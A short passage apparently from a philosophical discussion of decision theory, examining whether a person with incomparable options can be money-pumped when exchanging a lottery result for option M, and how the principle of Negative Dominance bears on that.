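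The answer also affects what counts as a money pump. Suppose she gives up M for the even chance, and the clinic then lets her exchange the result for M. Since she can't rank A or B against M, she may make the exchange whichever one she gets. If she prefers the even chance to M, planning to exchange either result for M leaves her with something worse than she could have had, so she should plan otherwise, for instance to keep whatever she gets. If she follows Negative Dominance, she never preferred the even chance, so she has lost nothing.
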